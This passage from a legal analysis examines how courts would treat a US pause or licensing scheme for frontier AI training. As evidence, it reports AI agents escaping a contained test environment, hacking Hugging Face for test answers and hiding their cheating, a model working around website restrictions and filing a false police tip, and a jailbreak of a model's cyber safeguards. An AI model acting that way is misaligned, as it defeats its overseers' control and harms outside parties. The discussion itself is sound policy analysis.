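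TikTok proposed milder measures, including disclosure, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government in 2021 and 2022. Citing *Ward*, the justices said these alternatives did not make the law invalid. They also noted that the ban was conditional, since TikTok could resume once it left Chinese control. The test statute is similarly conditional, because a developer can train after getting a license.

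Congress also passed the TikTok law because it feared that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw. This reason was much closer to censorship, and Gorsuch observed that one person's covert manipulation is another's "editorial discretion". The Court avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone, citing votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. A pause that passed by a few votes, after speeches about both cyberattacks and AI propaganda, would be harder to uphold this way.

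The justices stressed that their TikTok ruling was narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Gorsuch had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral, though he thought it served a compelling interest and was suitably tailored. Still, the case shows that a law can survive a First Amendment challenge even if it stops a huge amount of expression and rests on a prediction.

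### Stopping speech in advance

A developer would try to avoid this lenient review by calling the pause a prior restraint. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned a state law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge had used it against Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, which accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent prior restraints, but he allowed exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

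Forty years later, the Nixon administration sought something like the troopship exception when it asked for an order to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from continuing to print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court refused, six to three. It held in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying such an order.

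The requirement of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, which Mark and Scher apply to research secrecy, comes from an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only Justice Byron White joined. Later judges have also used the phrase. Several justices who voted for the newspapers also stressed that Congress had never authorized such an order, whereas a government defending a pause would at least have a statute.

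In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the hydrogen-bomb case, the government did have a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which let it seek orders against publishing restricted nuclear information. The trial judge accepted that the article wouldn't teach anybody to build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would injure press freedom, but wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war that would leave nobody with any freedoms to protect.

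Supporters of a pause reason in much the same way, so the government would quote him. But his ruling is weak authority because a trial judge's decision binds no other court, and because experience had already shown what hydrogen bombs could do. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent lets a speculative risk, even an existential one, justify a prior restraint.

They think a moratorium, unlike a licensing system, would risk being treated like these cases. The comparison is probably weaker than they suggest. Officials wanted to keep Near's newspaper, the Pentagon Papers and the bomb article from readers because of what those texts said, whereas a ban on training runs above a certain size doesn't single out any text. In *Arcara*, Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected a prior-restraint objection partly because the order closing the bookstore didn't depend on any finding that a particular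 book was unlawful. A judge who accepted that training is speech could use Burger's reasoning to treat even the Sanders-Casar pause as a neutral restriction. The harder question for that bill would then be whether a ban with no end date and no way to apply for permission restricts much more than necessary.

### What a license needs

Under the test statute, officials would decide case by case who may train, which would let them favor some developers. Courts can be strict about this kind of power. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, Ronald Freedman was convicted for showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, although the state conceded that they would have approved it. The Court reversed his conviction because the system made it too easy to suppress a lawful film. It held that a censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, that any delay before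 then must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. From *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards for AI licensing: clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The Court requires fewer procedural safeguards when a permit rule has nothing to do with the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), organizers of rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged a rule that required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. All nine justices upheld the rule. Because park officials weren't judging anyone's message, the city didn't have to follow *Freedman*'s safeguards, such as going to court whenever it refused a permit.

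Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they describe procedural safeguards as unnecessary for neutral rules of this kind. The justices still required standards definite enough to guide officials and to let a court check their decisions. Chicago's rule met that requirement. It listed 13 grounds for refusal, including an unreasonable danger to health or safety, and required officials to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal.

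The test statute does not yet satisfy *Thomas*. It specifies who may refuse a license and lets the developer appeal, but it sets no grounds for refusal, so an official could refuse for any reason and a judge would have no standard for reviewing the decision. Congress could fix this with a short amendment that limits refusals to a few stated dangers, such as a poorly secured data center or a record of models escaping test environments, and requires written reasons and deadlines for the agency and the court. Placing the burden of proof on the agency would go beyond what *Thomas* requires, but it would protect the law if a judge applied *Freedman*.

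The federal government's recent practice is a poor model for a lawful pause. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models that the Trump administration runs under a framework it had not published by mid-October. Developers outside the process couldn't even know which models it covered. If a court applied the First Amendment, it would probably strike down such a system for its secret standards alone.

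One advantage of licensing training rather than release is that it keeps the agency's decision further from content. Mark and Scher point out that safety tests on a finished language model usually consist of questions and written answers. If an agency refused release because of those answers, a judge might see the refusal as regulating content, especially if the answers concerned biological weapons. Before training, there are no answers to judge, so the agency must look at security, test plans and the developer's earlier models. The drawback is that every refusal rests on a prediction.

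### The test statute under intermediate scrutiny

Suppose Congress has added those standards and deadlines, and a judge assumes that training is speech. Leaving aside which branch of government may issue the rule, the judge would first ask whether the law is content-neutral. The threshold is neutral, and the agency's decisions probably are too, because it considers only safety. Salib and colleagues reason the same way about restrictions on weights, and the judges in *Corley* did so about DVD software.

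The government would then have to name an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important, so preventing dangerous AI systems from getting out of control would easily qualify. The government would also have to show that the problem is real, and events in 2026 made that much easier.

In July, more than a thousand AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a contained environment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, to find answers to their assigned task. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and exchanged messages acknowledging that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

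*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a different set of incidents, in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but one model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam.

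Mark and Scher thought in September 2025 that some courts would find loss of control too abstract to count as a danger, but it is less abstract now. Under *Turner* and *TikTok*, Congress may infer from these incidents that more capable systems will do more damage. That inference is at least as strong as the one about China in *TikTok*, which Congress drew without any known case of ByteDance handing over Americans' data on Beijing's orders.

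The developer would answer that neither incident happened during training. In both, people had given a finished or nearly finished model a task and access to computers, and had failed to contain it properly. The government could reply that a developer can't guarantee containment before it knows what the model can do, so the sensible time to check is before the run. A judge applying intermediate scrutiny would probably accept this, because the question is only whether the law helps directly and effectively.

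### Whether 10^26 operations is the right line

The threshold is the weakest part of the government's case. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power involved, and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

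The test statute would therefore have missed most of a leading company's models in the year that supplied the evidence for it. It might also have missed the models involved in the incidents. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false police tip, and Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest. The government would need to find out how much computation produced the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the answer were below 10^26, the developer's lawyer would question what harm the law was meant to prevent.

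The problem grows while the law is in force. If developers get three times as much out of each operation every year as they did the year before, a model that needs just over 10^26 training operations when the law takes effect could be matched by an equally capable one that needs only about 1.1 × 10^25 when the law expires 24 months later.

Under intermediate scrutiny the government has a decent answer. The Supreme Court said in *TikTok* that Congress need not deal with a whole problem at once, and that a law doesn't violate the First Amendment merely by covering too little. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the largest runs are still a reasonable place to look for the most capable models. His figures help the government on one point. If Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without a license, the law leaves developers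 a great deal of room to speak, and the burden is hard to call excessive.

Congress could choose a better threshold by basing it on evidence. It could first require developers to report how many operations they used to train each model, compare those reports with test results, and let the agency adjust the threshold within limits set by the statute. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, would cover more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones, such as scientific models that can't act on a network. A trigger based on what a model can do would fit the danger more closely, but developers often can't know a model's abilities before training.

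The test statute would probably pass intermediate scrutiny if it had proper licensing standards and a threshold that Congress could explain. But if the record showed that the law missed nearly every model that had caused trouble, a judge could reasonably find that it does not advance its aim. The broader Sanders-Casar pause would have a harder time passing the same test.

### The test statute under strict scrutiny

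The result changes if the judge decides that the law restricts speech based on its content and applies strict scrutiny. This could happen if the agency refused licenses because of what models might tell people, for example about pathogens.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much proof the Court can demand. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the studies showed correlation but not causation, and that the measured effects were small and about the same as those of television cartoons. He refused to give California the deference that Congress had received in *Turner*, because the law in *Turner* was content-neutral. He wrote that under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will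 not suffice".

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than California had in *Brown*. The companies acknowledged them, and nobody needs a statistical study to connect an AI agent with a break-in it carried out. But they prove a smaller danger than the one supporters of a pause fear most. Nobody has reported deaths from either incident, and a judge could ask how the government gets from stolen test answers to a catastrophe. Even Scalia would have taken this evidence seriously in support of a law meant to prevent break-ins, but a law meant to prevent human extinction still relies on expert forecasts, which *Brown* gives a judge strong grounds to reject.

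A national security justification might make a pause easier to defend. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government forbid American activists to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. It applied a standard more demanding than intermediate scrutiny but did not require proof that the teaching would lead to any particular attack. Mark and Scher think this precedent would fit AI-assisted biological weapons better than loss of control, since the fear in *Holder* was also that help would reach violent people. But the activists worked directly with designated groups, which a company does not do by training a model.

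The threshold would also matter more. In *Brown*, the Court took the gaps in California's law, which did not restrict violent cartoons, as a sign that the state might not really be pursuing its stated aim. A developer would make the same argument against a law that requires a license for one run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not for ten capable models trained just below the threshold. The government could cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that a law need not be perfectly tailored. The government's argument works when a law covers the worst part of a problem, and Kaplan's figures make it doubtful that the test statute does.

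### The milder rules a court would raise

Under strict scrutiny, most of the dispute would be about less restrictive alternatives, which the government must prove would be ineffective. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Court struck down a federal law that required cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only late at night. Households could instead ask their cable company to block the channels, and the government had not shown that this option would be ineffective if properly advertised.

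Coleman, the FIRE witness, told Kentucky legislators to rely on existing laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination and to avoid special rules for AI. Those laws work reasonably well when a person uses a model to harm somebody. They do little about an agent that breaks into a company's computers unprompted, because computer-crime laws generally punish people who meant to get in. The developer would face civil liability, but only after the damage.

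The next alternatives are disclosure and outside audits, and several states already require some disclosure. Those state laws could matter even under intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics, partly because the state hadn't seriously considered less restrictive measures that had worked elsewhere. Congress could avoid that problem by studying the state laws and explaining why they fall short. In *TikTok*, the possibility of requiring disclosure instead did not defeat the law, but the Court was not applying strict scrutiny.

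A rule requiring developers to remove hacking manuals or virology papers from their training data would be harder for the government to defend constitutionally than a pause, even though training could continue. Officials would be choosing which texts a developer may use, and a judge could easily find that this restricts content.

A containment rule is the alternative that would trouble the government most. Congress could let anyone train a model of any size, as long as the developer keeps it off the open internet until tests are complete. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its October findings, so the measure is feasible. It would also directly address both incidents in the government's evidence without restricting training.

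The Hugging Face break-in is the government's best reply, because those agents were supposed to be contained. But a single escape shows only that one company's precautions failed, and a judge could say that Congress should have tried stricter ones first. In the *TikTok* case, officials had spent years negotiating a milder arrangement before Congress acted, and Gorsuch relied on that history when he found the law tailored to the problem. Congress would have a much better chance of defending a pause under strict scrutiny if it first imposed containment rules, watched them fail and recorded the failures.

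## Which body may order a pause

The free-speech arguments assume that whoever ordered the pause had the power to do so. In the United States, only Congress clearly has that power over training nationwide. A federal agency might still try under an existing law, the President by declaring an emergency, a state by passing its own law, or a judge by issuing an injunction in a private lawsuit. The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

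### Congress

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and a frontier training run is commercial. The chips may come from Taiwan, the data center may be in Texas, and the company sells the finished model everywhere. A university that trained a huge model without charging anyone for it would have a slightly better argument that Congress lacks this power, but *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) probably defeats it. Angel Raich, a patient in California, used marijuana that two caregivers grew for her free of charge. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this because homegrown marijuana as a whole affects the national market.

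A harder question is how much of the decision Congress may hand to an agency. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever exercises the power, and the test statute arguably doesn't, because it sets no grounds for refusing a license. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, because Congress hadn't said when he should do so.

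The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for delegating too much legislative power since the mid-1930s, and *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how little guidance Congress must give an agency. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission decides how much to collect. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given away its taxing power, but the Court upheld the fund, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority, and she found both in a requirement to raise a "sufficient" amount for specified services.

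*Touby v. United States* (1991) is a helpful precedent for a temporary ban. All nine justices upheld a law that let the Attorney General ban a new drug for a limited time to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". If Congress let the agency refuse licenses only for stated dangers, as the free-speech cases suggest it should, the test statute would very probably survive. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented in *Consumers' Research* with two colleagues, wants stricter limits but accepts that officials may find facts. He would probably be more comfortable with an agency deciding whether a data center is secure than whether a model is too dangerous to exist.

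### An agency with an old law

An agency that ordered a pause without a new statute would run into the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but it had already used similar reasoning against a moratorium. During the pandemic, federal health officials banned many evictions under a 1944 law that mentions fumigation, pest extermination and "other measures". In 2021 the Court let landlords resume evictions, reasoning that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to grant so much power. An agency that halted billion-dollar training runs under an old product-safety law would probably lose for the same reason.

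*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) removed another advantage agencies had. For forty years judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they now decide for themselves which reading is best.

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the test statute. The Act lets the government collect information from industry, which gave the reporting rule some legal basis. Biden did not try to make developers get permission to train, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

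### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

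On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign person could use either of two Anthropic models. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it turned both models off for everyone.

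The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Amazon's findings thus gave weak support for singling out Fable, though Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had an interest in the result.

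Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chip technology to China. As authority for this letter, Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

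The second ground fits the letter badly, because the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that foreign spies might want models with such hacking skills, but it finds no precedent for using this rule against every foreigner in the world.

### Whether access is an export

Nobody shipped anything abroad when a customer in Toronto typed a question into Fable, but export rules treat some events inside the United States as exports. For example, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in Ohio, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The question is whether letting somebody use a model "releases" it.

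Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is not, because a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that merely potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the underlying technology or source code isn't transferred.

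In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Critics take this as a sign that existing law didn't already grant that power. The bill supports their argument only modestly, because judges give little weight to a later Congress's view of what an earlier law meant.

Commerce could answer that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to recovering source code from object code, which engineers can sometimes do, slowly and imperfectly. Yet the rules expressly exclude object code from the category of exports that happen on American soil. It would be odd if the possibility of copying mattered for models but not for object code.

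Another theory would treat the models' answers as exports. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which could include working instructions for a cyberattack. But that theory would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and the letter covered every use of the two models, including drafting a contract. He thought a ban that broad would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

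The critics have the better reading of the rules, but they might still have lost in court. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials plainly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. FedEx sued in 2019, arguing that the rules made it liable for the contents of packages it couldn't realistically inspect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), and an appeals court agreed in 2022. *Loper Bright* may help challengers less than usual here because it interpreted the statute from which Congress exempted export controls.

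### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the export order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells drafting and case-management tools to lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported Legion's argument that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 Act and the main emergency-powers law. Legion also argued that the models were informational materials, which Congress has shielded from emergency controls.

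The government dropped the license requirements before a judge could rule. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. On 30 June he told the company it no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day.

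Anthropic had also made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the dispute was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge answered that question, so Commerce could rely on the same reading of the law again.

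### Why the order did not reach training

The order covered two finished models, so Anthropic remained free to train new models of any size throughout the 18 days. Export law applies when technology passes to a foreigner, and an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas sends nothing to anyone. Even the theory that each answer a model gives is an export requires someone abroad to receive it.

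Export controls could affect training only indirectly, through staff. If the weights are controlled technology, an engineer who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident can't work with them without a license. Rozenshtein warns that this rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The rule would slow training at laboratories that depend on foreign talent, but a company could continue with the rest of its staff.

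A ban on release also reduces the revenue that pays for the next model. But a developer with enough money could keep an unreleased model for its own use, including research on a successor. If legislators fear that a model might escape its test environment, an order on access or release comes too late. Pausing the training run itself would require a different legal power.

### Licensing without a license law

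On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce letter, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with frontier developers. The order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the administration then compelled Anthropic to act. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

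The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank leans Democratic and the article is hostile to Trump throughout, but the sequence of events supports its main claim. By early August the administration had reportedly finished its secret framework for the most capable models. Conner, who also wrote that article, pointed out in October that it was unclear who had seen the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the two models in June while evaluating them, according to The Next Web.

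A system of requests is hard to challenge, because judges usually review final decisions and a company that agrees to wait has not received one. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court did stop a Rhode Island commission that had used little more than letters and police visits to press distributors to drop "objectionable" books. A developer could cite that case if officials used informal threats to restrict what a model may express, but it would have to be willing to anger the officials who clear its launches.

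Officials could use the same method against training, perhaps by offering a quick launch review to a company that delayed its next run. If the company refused, no statute would make the run itself illegal. In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create such a process, with access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override executive decisions.

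### The President's emergency powers

The President cannot order companies to stop training on the authority of his office alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had ordered to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power.

The most likely statute for a pause is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the President regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Trump relied on the Act for his 2025 tariffs, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorize tariffs.

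That ruling does not directly settle whether the Act authorizes a pause. Tariffs are a tax, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, whereas a pause is a prohibition, and the Act does mention prohibiting transactions. But the Court showed that it would not read broad words in an emergency law as granting every power a President might find useful. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, invoked the major questions doctrine, while the three liberal justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Either approach would be a problem for a President who used the Act to halt an industry's research at home.

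The President would also have to identify a foreign connection to a training run in Tennessee. His lawyers could point to foreign investors in the developers, or argue that foreign spies would steal the weights. The first argument would let a President control almost any large American company with a foreign shareholder, and judges would probably resist it. The second is more plausible, but it supports a security rule better than it supports a ban on training.

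The Act also excludes informational materials, such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the emergency law is therefore an even shakier basis for the Fable order than the export rules that Commerce used. The government could respond that a ban on training would not restrict existing material, but it would still have difficulty finding a foreign transaction.

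Courts usually defer to presidents on national security. In the separate case over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). That may be a reason for caution about buying a model, but the argument would be awkward for an administration that claimed the expertise to decide which models were too dangerous to train.

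### A state

States have a general power to protect health and safety, so California could ban large training runs within its borders without a special grant of authority. Developers would then run them elsewhere. To have much effect, the state would have to forbid the sale in California of any model trained without a license, wherever the training took place.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes a state law ordering a pause more plausible than it sounds. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Pork producers argued that the ban violated the Constitution's implied limits on state interference with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects how businesses operate elsewhere,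 as long as it doesn't favor local companies over outsiders. A California rule on models could hardly favor local companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there.

The pork producers lost partly because several justices found they hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Six of the nine still thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's local benefits. A developer that had to stop training nationwide to keep its California customers would have better evidence of a burden than the producers did. The state would answer that a model's cyberattacks would harm Californians too. Preventing that harm is a more tangible local benefit than satisfying moral objections to how farmers in Iowa keep their pigs.

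The federal government might remove the states' power to order a pause before a court ruled on these questions. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws. It tells the Attorney General to sue states over laws the Justice Department considers unconstitutional, and it revives funding conditions similar to some that Congress considered but left out of a 2025 budget law (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). An executive order can't itself cancel a state law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expects states to challenge any concrete step taken under this one. The order also tells White House advisers to seek legislation that would override state laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

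Congress, unlike the order, can preempt state law. A bipartisan House draft bill released in June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state pause on training would be an obvious example of such a law.

Congress would have to word the ban carefully. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order state legislatures not to pass laws. Congress may regulate private companies, or give them a federal right to do something, and so override conflicting state rules. The House draft could probably meet this requirement because it would also impose duties on large developers. If it did, a state pause would fail no matter how strong the state's evidence of danger was.

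### A judge in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying "more capable AI systems", according to a summary from the legal news service Mealey's (*California Section 17200*, 2026). No legislature had imposed such a ban. Unlike the Commerce letter, the injunction would restrict training directly.

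The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). This wording closely follows California's definition of a nuisance, an old legal category that includes foul smoke and polluted water. The plaintiffs' evidence includes the year's hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

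Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the companies' AI. The claim makes sense in a California court, because in 2023 the state Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna. Federal courts are now much less receptive to such claims.

Bringing the suit is easier than winning an injunction. California judges may decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to manage complex economic policy, and a request to freeze the country's leading AI developers seems a strong candidate for refusal. Judges also cannot use unfair-competition law to forbid what the legislature has deliberately allowed. The companies would argue that California considered frontier AI and chose to require safety frameworks and incident reports. The nonprofits could reply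 that requiring a company to publish a safety plan does not give it permission to build something dangerous.

The companies also train many of their models outside California, and the state's courts presume that state law doesn't apply to conduct elsewhere, so the nonprofits would have to show that the decisions they object to happened at headquarters. Even if they won, the order would bind only the five defendants, and other companies could keep training.

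The suit is only a few weeks old, and no judge appears to have ruled on it. Its biggest disadvantage is that the nonprofits in San Francisco have to prove their case, whereas developers would carry the burden of proof if they challenged a statutory pause under rational-basis review. The incidents of 2026 better support ordering a company to secure its test environments than forbidding it to train anything more capable.

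## Vague definitions, lost property and the timing of lawsuits

A developer that lost on free speech and accepted that Congress had the power to order a pause could still sue on grounds open to any regulated business. It could argue that the law is too vague to obey, that the government owes it compensation for idle equipment, or that officials refused its license without a fair hearing. Only the vagueness argument is likely to persuade a court to strike down any part of a pause, and it is a much greater threat to the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence than to the test statute. Timing could matter as much as any of these arguments, because a law that lasts 24 months may expire before the courts finish reviewing it.

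### What counts as superintelligence

Due process requires a criminal law to tell ordinary people what it forbids and to give prosecutors and judges a standard to apply. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a clause in a federal law that set a 15-year minimum sentence for felons who illegally possessed a gun and had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The clause counted any crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and prosecutors said it covered Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun. Justice Scalia wrote that judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, guess how risky it was, and then guess how much risk was enough.

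The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance", from Sanders and Casar's summary, leaves similar gaps because it doesn't specify which humans or how many domains. Current models already write better code than most adults, though perhaps not better than the best programmers. If the benchmark is the average adult, prosecutors might be able to charge companies for products already on sale. Which systems somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level also depends on whether that person is an amateur or works at a rival laboratory. The narrower wording that Stan reports, "most" domains or tasks, helps only if somebody has listed the domains.

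The government would have a respectable answer. Scalia wrote in *Johnson* that he did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did, and a judge in a superintelligence case would have a real system and its test results to examine. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which involved a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said that business regulations can be less precise than other laws because companies can take advice or ask officials what a rule means. It also said that a requirement of intent makes a law less vague. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would punish anyone who "attempts" to violate the ban, and an attempt normally requires intent.

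Courts tolerate less vagueness as the punishment grows. A judge would probably find "match or exceed" too vague to support a sentence of up to 20 years unless the system was far beyond human ability in almost everything. Congress could fix much of this by writing the tests and passing scores into the law.

A compute threshold is much safer, because a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Developers often train a model further after the main run, so some doubt remains about whether that computation counts. California's law on frontier developers includes it in the total. The test statute doesn't address it, but judges would more likely interpret the phrase "training run" than strike down a law whose meaning is clear in most cases.

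### Clear lines and how to avoid them

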